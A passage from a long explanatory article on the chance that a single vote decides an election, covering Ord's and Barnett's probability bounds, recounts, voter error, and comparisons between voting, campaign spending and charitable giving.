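The coin-toss model also has a single peak, so the bound applies to it. Anyone who accepts Brennan's chance of a tie must therefore also accept that the trailing candidate's chance of winning is at most 9 × 10^-2653. Ord thinks events have already refuted such odds. In 1985, almost 2.5 million people voted in the Australian state of Victoria, and control of the upper house depended on a single vote in one province.

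For a parliament, Ord applies the bound twice. If a constituency has n₁ voters and there are n₂ equal constituencies, the chance that a vote decides control is at least

(2p_u1/n₁) × (2p_u2/n₂)

p_u1 is the local underdog's chance of winning, and p_u2 is the national underdog's chance of winning given a tie in the voter's own constituency. If these chances are 25 and 10 percent, the minimum is 1/(10n₁n₂), or about one divided by ten times the whole electorate.

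Multiplying two worst-case probabilities can give a lower bound far below a realistic estimate. Suppose a US House district has 325,000 voters and tied polls, in a year when the party behind nationally has a 15 percent chance of winning the House. Ord's formula, halved to give the chance of changing the winner, guarantees only about 1 in 940 million, while the forecast for 2026 implied about 1 in 2 million. The bound is therefore good for refuting absurdly low estimates but much less useful for working out what a vote is worth.

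Gelman welcomed the proof in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). He added that people who assign "ridiculously small probabilities" tend not to be fans of democracy. This doesn't fit Brennan's case very well. Brennan had argued that there is no duty to vote, which tiny probabilities support, but also that those who do vote must vote well, which tiny probabilities weaken.

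In the comments, Gelman pointed out that 1/n can't be a minimum for California, where the chance of a tied presidential vote is far below 1 in 20 million. Another reader replied that Ord's minimum is 1/n only when the race is even. If the underdog in California had a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, the minimum for 20 million voters would be 1 in 10 billion.

### Barnett's stronger bound

Barnett independently found a similar proof with a higher minimum. It rests on two assumptions about the votes of everyone else:

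- **Partial Unimodality:** the leading candidate is at least as likely to get exactly half the vote as any particular smaller share.
- **Narrow Upsets:** if the leader fails to win a majority, there is at least a 50 percent chance that she finishes within ten percentage points of her opponent.

Let u be the chance that the leader fails to win a majority. By Narrow Upsets, the chance that she gets between 45 and 50 percent is at least u/2. In an electorate of N people, that range contains about N/20 possible results. By Partial Unimodality, the tie is at least as likely as any of the others, so

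d ≥ (u/2) ÷ (N/20) = 10u/N

where d is the chance of a decisive vote. With a million other voters and a 10 percent chance of an upset, at least 5 percent of the probability falls on 50,000 results, so the tie has a chance of at least 1 in a million.

The minimum is five times Ord's because Narrow Upsets puts half of the underdog's probability into a tenth of the possible results.

| Underdog's chance | Ord's minimum | Barnett's minimum |
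|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/n | 5/n |
| 30% | 0.6/n | 3/n |
| 10% | 0.2/n | 1/n |
| 1% | 0.02/n | 0.1/n |

The Narrow Upsets assumption is cautious. Barnett found 12 US Senate races from 2010 to 2018 in which the leader in the polls lost, and the margin was under ten points in all but one of them, Kansas in 2014.

If the chance of deciding the election is only 1/N, a vote in Brennan's example is worth $134.92. A candidate polling at 49.5 percent surely has a better than 10 percent chance of winning, and if that chance were 40 percent, the vote would be worth at least about $540.

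### Forecasts with two peaks

Partial Unimodality is easier to doubt. Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, accept the rest of Barnett's argument but think realistic forecasts can have two peaks. Suppose the polls put Daisy at 52 percent, but one group of voters is hard to reach. If the pollsters have corrected for this, she will get about 52 percent, and if they haven't, she will get about 48. Either result could then be more likely than her getting 50 percent.

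A late event could have the same effect. Liron and Enoch imagine a terrorist attack just before the election that moves 4 percent of voters from Daisy, the more dovish candidate, to Donald. They also imagine a guru whose followers make up 4 percent of the electorate and vote as instructed, and a close poll that brings out a minority group that usually stays home. As evidence that such things happen, they note that pollsters in 2016 had too few white voters without college degrees in their samples and that some voters moved to Trump late in the campaign.

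Two peaks can break Barnett's assumption without making a tie very unlikely. Liron and Enoch do not calculate how deep the valley would be, so the following figures are a new calculation, not theirs. Put one bell curve at 48 percent and another at 52. A tie is 2 points from either peak, so its chance depends only on the width of the curves and not on which scenario is likelier:

| Standard deviation of each peak | Chance of a tie |
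|---|---|
| 1 point | 5.4/n |
| 0.7 points | about 1/n |
| 0.5 points | 0.03/n |

When each peak is 1 point wide, there is a clear valley at 50 percent and Partial Unimodality is false, yet the chance of a tie is still well above 1/n. The objection works only if each peak is much narrower. A voter who knew whether the poll was biased, or whether the attack would happen, would have to be able to predict the result to within about half a point.

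Ordinary forecasts are much less precise than that. The Pennsylvania illustration used a standard deviation of 5 points in the margin, which is 2.5 points in a candidate's share. A forecast with the same overall spread but two equally likely peaks, at 48 and 52 percent, would have a standard deviation of 1.5 points around each peak. The chance of a tie would then be about 11/n.

Liron and Enoch's most direct example of a two-peaked forecast is Nate Silver's model of the 2014 Senate elections. Republicans were most likely to end up with 52 seats, but 49 or 50 seats were more likely than 51. However, this is a forecast of seats, while Partial Unimodality is about votes within one race. When several close races tend to go the same way, a middle seat total can be less likely than the totals on either side, even if the forecast for each race has a single peak.

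Barnett suggested to Liron and Enoch that voters will rarely know where a forecast's valleys are. They tentatively reply that uncertainty about the shape of the forecast is different from uncertainty about the result, and that voters may know a lot about their own local race. But a voter who doesn't know where the peaks are has to average over their possible locations, which fills in the valleys. Averaging over the coin's possible biases corrected Brennan's model in the same way.

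### How often elections come down to one vote

Mulligan and Hunter examined 16,577 contested US House elections between 1898 and 1992 and 40,036 state legislative elections between 1968 and 1989. In the official returns, one House race, a 1910 contest in New York, had a one-vote margin (20,685 to 20,684). Two state races were tied and seven had one-vote margins. About 1 in 100,000 votes in the House elections, and 1 in 15,000 in the state elections, went to a candidate who tied or won by one vote. In the published article, Mulligan and Hunter (2003) revised the House figure to 1 in 89,000.

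The frequency was roughly 2/n, falling in inverse proportion to the size of the electorate, as the 1/n rule predicts. It rose with size only among the smallest House races, perhaps because close contests attract more voters.

Liron and Enoch cite this study as possible evidence against Partial Unimodality, because the closest results were rarer than expected. Only 29 state races had margins of 1 to 4 votes, compared with 39 at 11 to 14 votes and 46 at 21 to 24. But the valleys they describe are a few percentage points wide, much wider than this gap of a few votes. House margins between 0 and 4 percent were spread almost evenly. Pooling thousands of elections could still hide valleys in individual ones, so the data don't rule them out.

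Changes after the first count are a likelier explanation for the missing near-ties. Mulligan and Hunter searched old newspapers for the ten races that the records listed as tied or one vote apart, and only five stayed that way. In Massachusetts, a recount changed a one-vote margin to 31 votes. In North Dakota, a second recount gave the seat to the other candidate by six votes. Rhode Island settled a tie by holding another election two months later. Using the latest counts lowers Mulligan and Hunter's preliminary estimate of the frequency from 2/n to 1/n.

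### Recounts and courts

One objection is that a single vote can never decide an election if officials and judges settle every very close one. Brennan made a version of this objection on Bleeding Heart Libertarians in 2012, writing that counting errors and lawsuits make it artificial to talk about a deciding vote at all.

A numerical example shows why this leaves the probability unchanged. Suppose any margin under 500 votes leads to recounts and lawsuits. Daisy's chance of being declared the winner rises steadily from zero when she is 500 votes behind to 100 percent when she is 500 ahead. Each extra vote in this range raises her chance by 1 in 1,000. If each exact margin has a 1 in 1 million chance, the final margin has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling in this range. The chance that one vote changes the winner is therefore 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 1 million.

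A perfect count gives the same answer. The vote would then matter at only two margins, each with a 1 in 1 million chance of occurring. At either margin, the vote would change the candidate's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, so the total chance of deciding the election is again 1 in 1 million.

The answer would be the same if judges ignored the ballots and tossed a coin whenever the margin was under 500. An extra vote in the middle of that zone would change nothing. But a vote that moved Daisy into the zone would raise her chance of winning from zero to one half, and a vote that moved her out at the top would raise it from one half to one.

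Gelman and colleagues proved the general result. No matter how the chance of winning rises from zero to one, the increases from single votes must add up to one. The result requires only that the disputed zone be narrow compared with the forecast's uncertainty, so that every margin inside it is about equally likely. Their example is a zone within half a percentage point of a tie and a forecast accurate to about 2 points.

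A reader of Gelman's post recalled a real case of this, the 2008 Senate race in Minnesota. The Republican Norm Coleman led the first count by 215 votes out of about 2.8 million, but after a recount and a court case, the Democrat Al Franken won by 312. The proof would fail if votes had no influence at any margin. To illustrate this, another reader imagined an intelligence officer who discovers that a foreign power has rigged Florida's voting machines. The officer could expect an evenly split vote and still know that one more ballot would have no effect.

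### Effects on margins and party positions

A vote also changes the winning margin, and politicians may respond to that even when the winner is never in doubt. In a footnote to the 80,000 Hours article, Wiblin says parties constantly adjust their positions to stay competitive. If young Americans voted at the same rate as older ones, 70 percent instead of 42, any party that failed to court them would soon be irrelevant. On this view, a vote has a high chance of moving every party slightly towards people like the voter. Under proportional representation, a vote may also change which parties form a coalition and how much influence each has.

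If votes move party platforms, each vote has a good chance of a tiny effect instead of a tiny chance of a huge one. Wiblin expects the two differences to "roughly cancel out", leaving the value of a vote about the same, but gives no calculation and admits that one would be hard to make. With recounts, the combined effect of the votes is fixed because the candidate's chance of winning has to rise from zero to one. Nothing similar fixes the total amount by which votes can move party platforms, which could be larger or smaller than the gap between the candidates.

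The two values clearly differ for someone in a safe state, where the chance of deciding the election is close to zero but a vote still changes the margin by one. One reader of Gelman's post votes in such a state to help send a message that the result is not in question. It is less clear how much politicians listen to such messages. Brennan noted on Bleeding Heart Libertarians that political scientists are sceptical that election winners receive mandates at all.

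## Objections to acting on the estimate: voter error, research time and tiny chances

The estimates so far assume that the voter knows which candidate is better. Suppose instead that a voter picks the better candidate with probability q. If that vote decides the election, the world gains the full stakes, B, with probability q and loses them with probability 1 − q. The average effect is

qB − (1 − q)B = (2q − 1)B

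An estimate that assumes the voter is certain to be right must be multiplied by 2q − 1, where q is the probability that the voter is right. Someone who is 75 percent likely to be right keeps half the value, as Wiblin notes in the article for 80,000 Hours. At 50 percent the expected value is zero, and at 40 percent the vote does expected harm equal to a fifth of the original estimate.

Voting can still be worthwhile for someone who is only slightly better than chance at picking the better candidate. If a vote for the better candidate is worth $3,000, a voter who is right 51 percent of the time does an expected $60 of good.

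The formula assumes that a wrong choice does as much harm as a right choice does good. Wiblin thinks the better candidate is easiest to spot when the gap between candidates is large, which would make mistakes less harmful. Suppose a voter chooses correctly in three elections out of four, and the stakes in those three are twice as high as in the fourth. The voter then does 71 percent as much good as someone who always chooses correctly, compared with 50 percent if the stakes were equal in all four. But a voter drawn to dangerous candidates would make the worst mistakes when the stakes were highest, and would do less good than the formula implies.

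### Better odds, worse mistakes

Brennan and another philosopher, Christopher Freiman, raised the problem of voter error in a 2023 article, *Why Swing-State Voting Is Not Effective Altruism*. Freiman's *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* (2025) lists the article as a reply to several defenders of voting, including Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, and Barnett. Brennan's 2021 talk on the same theme had a more qualified title, *Why Swing State Voting is Not (Usually) Effective Altruism*.

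Brennan had already explained on 200 Proof Liberals why a higher chance of deciding the election can also weaken the case for voting. If a swing voter in New Mexico can do $50,000 of expected good, a voter there who chooses badly can do $50,000 of expected harm.

*It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020), a post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, adds that votes cancel out. It suggests that if voting for a Democrat is like giving $5,000 to charity, voting for a Republican is like stealing $5,000. But the chance of a decisive vote already reflects how other people are likely to vote, so an opponent's ballot doesn't make one's own worth less. Cancelling is a problem for general appeals to vote, which achieve nothing on average if the people who respond split evenly between the candidates.

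The same post calls the effective altruists' message "probably false but also useful", because the people who hear it are the kind it is good to have voting. These two claims are hard to reconcile. A thousand extra votes are about a thousand times as likely to change the winner as one, so if turning out the whole audience does good, the average member's vote does too. Voting could then fail to be worthwhile only if the members had better uses for their time.

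The post is more convincing about standards of evidence. Effective altruists compare charities using the best research they can find, but often just assign a number to the difference between two candidates. A proper comparison is hard because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* explains, the voter would have to estimate what each candidate is likely to achieve and what would follow from it. In *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, Neyman (2024) was fairly sure of the probability for Pennsylvania to within a factor of five, but warned that the estimates of how good things are for the world could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or even have the wrong sign.

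Brennan compared voting under such uncertainty to buying a lottery ticket without knowing the odds or the prize. *Political Beliefs, Uncertainty, and the Expected Value of Paralysis* (2020), a reply on the blog Philosophy Etc, points out that a voter doesn't need precise figures, only good reason to think the race is close and one candidate is better overall. Unknown effects could favour either side. Unless there is reason to expect them to favour one in particular, they push q towards one half but not below it, so they don't change which candidate looks better.

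A commenter suggested that the unknown effects might lean one way after all, because American politics tends to swing back and a good president might provoke a bad successor. The blog's author replied that many changes last, such as popular social services and gay marriage, and that there is little reason to expect a backlash to be as large as the progress that caused it. If a backlash typically undid a third of the good, the vote would be worth a third less, but it would still be worth casting for the same candidate.

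### Half the voters disagree

In a close election, about half the voters think the other candidate is better. A voter whose judgment is no better than theirs should put q at about 50 percent, which makes the vote worthless. This argument relies on epistemic modesty, the view that people should give weight to the opinions of others who are as likely to be right as they are. Wiblin thinks it has "some bite", but only if the other voters are epistemic peers, people who are as informed, capable and honest about the question as the voter is.

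Wiblin doubts that they are, because most people know little about politics. The article's evidence comes from Ilya Somin's book *Democracy and Political Ignorance*. Before the 2014 election, only 38 percent of Americans knew Republicans controlled the House. In another survey, 33 percent thought the government spent more on foreign aid than on Social Security, transportation or interest on the debt, although foreign aid was the smallest of the four. In an experiment Somin describes, most people wanted higher taxes on incomes above $250,000, but many of them then proposed a rate below the existing one.

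This evidence suggests that a careful voter can easily be better informed than average, but not that such a voter picks the better candidate more than half the time. In a near-tie, about half of all votes go to the better candidate, whichever one that is, so someone who is better than average at choosing is right more than half the time. But knowing who controls the House is a different skill from choosing well. If the best-informed tenth of voters also split evenly, belonging to that group would be no reason to trust one's own choice. If 60 percent of them chose the better candidate, a typical member's vote would have a fifth of its full value.

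Political engagement may not help much either. In *Hearing the Other Side* (2006), the political scientist Diana Mutz found that the people most active in politics tend to be the least able to explain their opponents' views. Someone can follow the news every day and still mostly learn one side's arguments.

Wiblin also points out that many voters aren't trying to choose the best candidate for the world. Some vote from habit or loyalty, and others for whatever suits their own family. This is a better reply, because such people may not disagree with an altruist. A farmer who votes for higher farm subsidies may have no view about which candidate is better for everyone. But if the voters who do care about everyone are also evenly split, the argument from modesty is as strong as before.

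Finally, Wiblin worries that if everyone were this modest, nobody would bother to become informed and elections would turn out worse. That is a good reason not to recommend modesty to the public, but it doesn't make any particular voter more likely to be right. Wiblin's suggestion of looking at polls from other countries is more useful here. A country may be evenly split while the rest of the world strongly prefers one candidate, and a voter who shares that preference then has most people in agreement, rather than only half.

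### The time it takes to choose well

Voting may take an hour, but choosing well can take much longer. In a passage that Econlib (2019) published from *Why It's OK to Ignore Politics*, Freiman compares voting to the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Students take the exam in a few hours but do most of the work long before it. One reader replied that voters, unlike students, can bring a cheat sheet, so many people can use one person's research.

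As a similar shortcut, Wiblin suggests asking someone bright who shares one's values and follows politics more closely. This saves most of the research time, but the vote is then only as good as the advice, and people may pick advisers who already agree with them.

Wiblin concedes that someone who starts from nothing might need a week's work to choose well, which would multiply the time voting takes by 10 to 100. People who already follow politics don't need this extra time. For everyone else, the value of a week of reading depends on how much it improves their choice. Suppose it raises q from 55 to 75 percent. The vote is then worth 50 percent of its full value instead of 10 percent. If a vote that is certain to be right is worth $32,000, the reading adds $12,800, or $320 an hour over a 40-hour week.

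### Voting compared with giving

That $320 an hour is a benefit to people in the voter's own country, and money can do much more good elsewhere. Wiblin supposes that $1 given to the best charity does as much good as $100 given to compatriots. A vote worth $100,000 then does as much good as a $1,000 donation to that charity, and the week of reading does as much good as donating $128, or $3.20 an hour. Most people with a job in a rich country could do more good by working that week and donating some of their pay.

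The table applies Wiblin's conversion to several estimates of what a swing-state vote is worth.

| Value of a vote for the better candidate | Equivalent donation if certain | If 75% likely to be right | If 55% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $30 | $15 | $3 |
| $32,000 | $320 | $160 | $32 |
| $87,500 | $875 | $438 | $88 |
| $100,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $100 |

For a voter who has already decided, an hour at the polls compares well with an hour's pay in most of these cases, though not at the lowest estimate. The conversion also undervalues some votes, because dividing by 100 makes sense only for benefits that stay in the country. A vote that increases foreign aid or lowers the risk of nuclear war also helps people abroad, and that benefit needs a separate estimate.

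In *A Quick Argument Against Voting*, Freiman describes a driver on the way to the polls who sees a ball hit a child in the eye. The driver can save the child's sight only by taking her to hospital and missing the vote. Clearly the driver should help the child. But a voter could also use the few hours needed to research and cast a vote to earn $50 for the Seva Foundation, an amount Freiman says is enough to prevent one person from going blind.

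Freiman calls the vote "inconsequential", which is the point in dispute. By the table's figures, a $50 donation does more good than a vote worth $3,000, but less than a vote worth $32,000 cast by someone who is 75 percent likely to be right. A reader also asked whether Freiman had worked overtime for charity on the last election day, or had just not voted.

In the 2025 article, Freiman takes no position on how much time people owe to others, but argues that whatever time they give should go where it does the most good. One of his examples is Harriet, a heart surgeon who operates for free. If voting would take time she could use to save a patient, she should operate instead. This is persuasive for Harriet, but it doesn't count against someone who would otherwise spend the hour watching television, since that hour was never set aside for helping others.

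Brennan and Freiman (2025), in *There Is No Institutional Duty to Vote*, acknowledge that voting doesn't always take time away from something better. Their clearest case against voting is that of a well-paid worker in Washington, DC, who could earn $100 in an hour and donate it. A vote there in 2020 had a 1 in 240 trillion chance of being decisive. Even if electing the better president were worth $875 billion, the vote would be worth about a third of a cent. Wiblin would agree about this worker, since he recommended voting only in competitive places.

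### What an extra vote costs

Someone who thinks an election is important can also spend money to win other people's votes. The table gives the most a donor should spend per vote. If a vote is worth $32,000 and the donor is certain which candidate is better, spending more than $320 to win it does less good than giving to the best charity.

Early estimates were far below that. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cost of Door-to-Door Canvassing Is $19 Per Vote, Research Finds* reported on work by the political scientists Donald Green and Alan Gerber. Wiblin takes a range of $30 to $100 per vote from the 2015 edition of their book *Get Out the Vote*, for methods that work, such as knocking on doors. These estimates come from experiments in which campaigns contact a random selection of voters and compare their turnout with that of the rest.

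Researchers Wiblin trusts think these figures are too low for big elections. Campaigns in those elections have already contacted the persuadable voters many times, so one more message has little effect. Wiblin considers $100 to $1,000 more typical, based on a 2020 study of television advertising in presidential races. Neyman guessed $1,000 for a swing-state vote in 2024.

We still have no reliable current figure for the cost per vote. Mann and Haenschen, in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, reject the common view that the effects of turnout methods are "settled science", partly because researchers often run their experiments in elections that attract little attention. *Epistemic Spot Check*, an analysis of donations to a congressional campaign, found that most papers in a 2024 review gave no direct cost per vote. One older study estimated $145 per vote,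 but it used data from elections between 1990 and 2000.

Organisers' own totals can be hard to interpret. *Keeping the Parties Going* (Ó Cearúil, Hilty and Ghosh, 2025) describes a 2024 programme of parties near early voting sites in seven states. The programme gave out $1.49 million in grants and drew an estimated 85,000 people, or about $17.50 per guest. Many of them would have voted anyway. If the parties brought out one extra voter for every 20 guests, each extra vote cost about $350 in grants alone.

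A donor who wants a particular candidate to win would have to pay even more. If 60 percent of the new voters support that candidate and 40 percent support the opponent, five new voters produce a net gain of one vote, at a cost of $1,750. This is the 2q − 1 adjustment again, with the share of supporters in place of q. Neyman points out that persuading someone to switch sides counts double, because it adds a vote to one side and takes one from the other.

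Votes are probably cheapest where campaigns have little money. According to Wiblin, the 2020 presidential campaigns and their allies had about $30 for each voter in the likely tipping-point states, while Joe Biden's campaign had $3 per voter in the Democratic primaries. Asking friends costs even less. Some experiments suggest that a personal appeal can make a friend up to 10 percentage points more likely to vote, so asking ten friends could add as much as one vote.

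At $1,000 a vote, Neyman estimated that donations to help Kamala Harris would save one life for every $10,000 to $100,000. The estimate is very rough and assumes that the government saves a life for each $10 million it spends well, and that the other candidate would waste the money. By comparison, Freiman uses $5,000 as the cost of saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation. Neyman still thought that helping Harris was better than any donation unrelated to AI, mainly because of a belief that she would handle AI policy better. Someone who disagreed about AI policy could reach the opposite conclusion using the same arithmetic.

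### Ignoring tiny chances

Some people accept the arithmetic but think a 1 in 10 million chance is too small to bother with. The philosopher Derek Parfit answered this objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He allowed that it may be reasonable to ignore a tiny chance of affecting a few people. But suppose that each component of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance, every day, of failing and causing a catastrophe. Engineers who ignored that chance would be making a terrible mistake, because there are many components in many reactors and a catastrophe would happen fairly soon.

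The comparison with voting is imperfect because one person votes in perhaps 15 presidential elections, which at 1 in 10 million each still leaves almost no chance of ever deciding one. The chances add up only across people. If 100,000 people in a swing state each have a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the winner, together they have a chance of about 1 in 100. A rule that lets each of them ignore their own chance therefore lets the group ignore a 1 in 100 chance of changing who governs the country.

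Another objection is that chances below some probability should be ignored. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, which would exclude the chance of deciding almost any national election. Bradley Monton defends ignoring tiny chances in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), but suggests a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Under that rule even a vote in Washington, DC, would count, although its expected value would be less than a cent.

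A theory with no such limit also has a problem. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that it may recommend giving up any sure benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something vastly better. A theory that avoids this must either sometimes let people pass up enormous gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or deny that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C.

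A person could reject the most extreme of these gambles, such as a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of an astronomical reward, and still take seriously a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election. The benefit of deciding an election is large but limited, and we can estimate the probability from polls and past elections.

A limit as high as Buffon's also has a strange consequence. An organiser who can bring out 10,000 voters for one candidate has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the winner, which is above the limit, so the organiser should take it into account. Yet each of those voters could apply the same limit, conclude that their own vote doesn't matter, and stay home.
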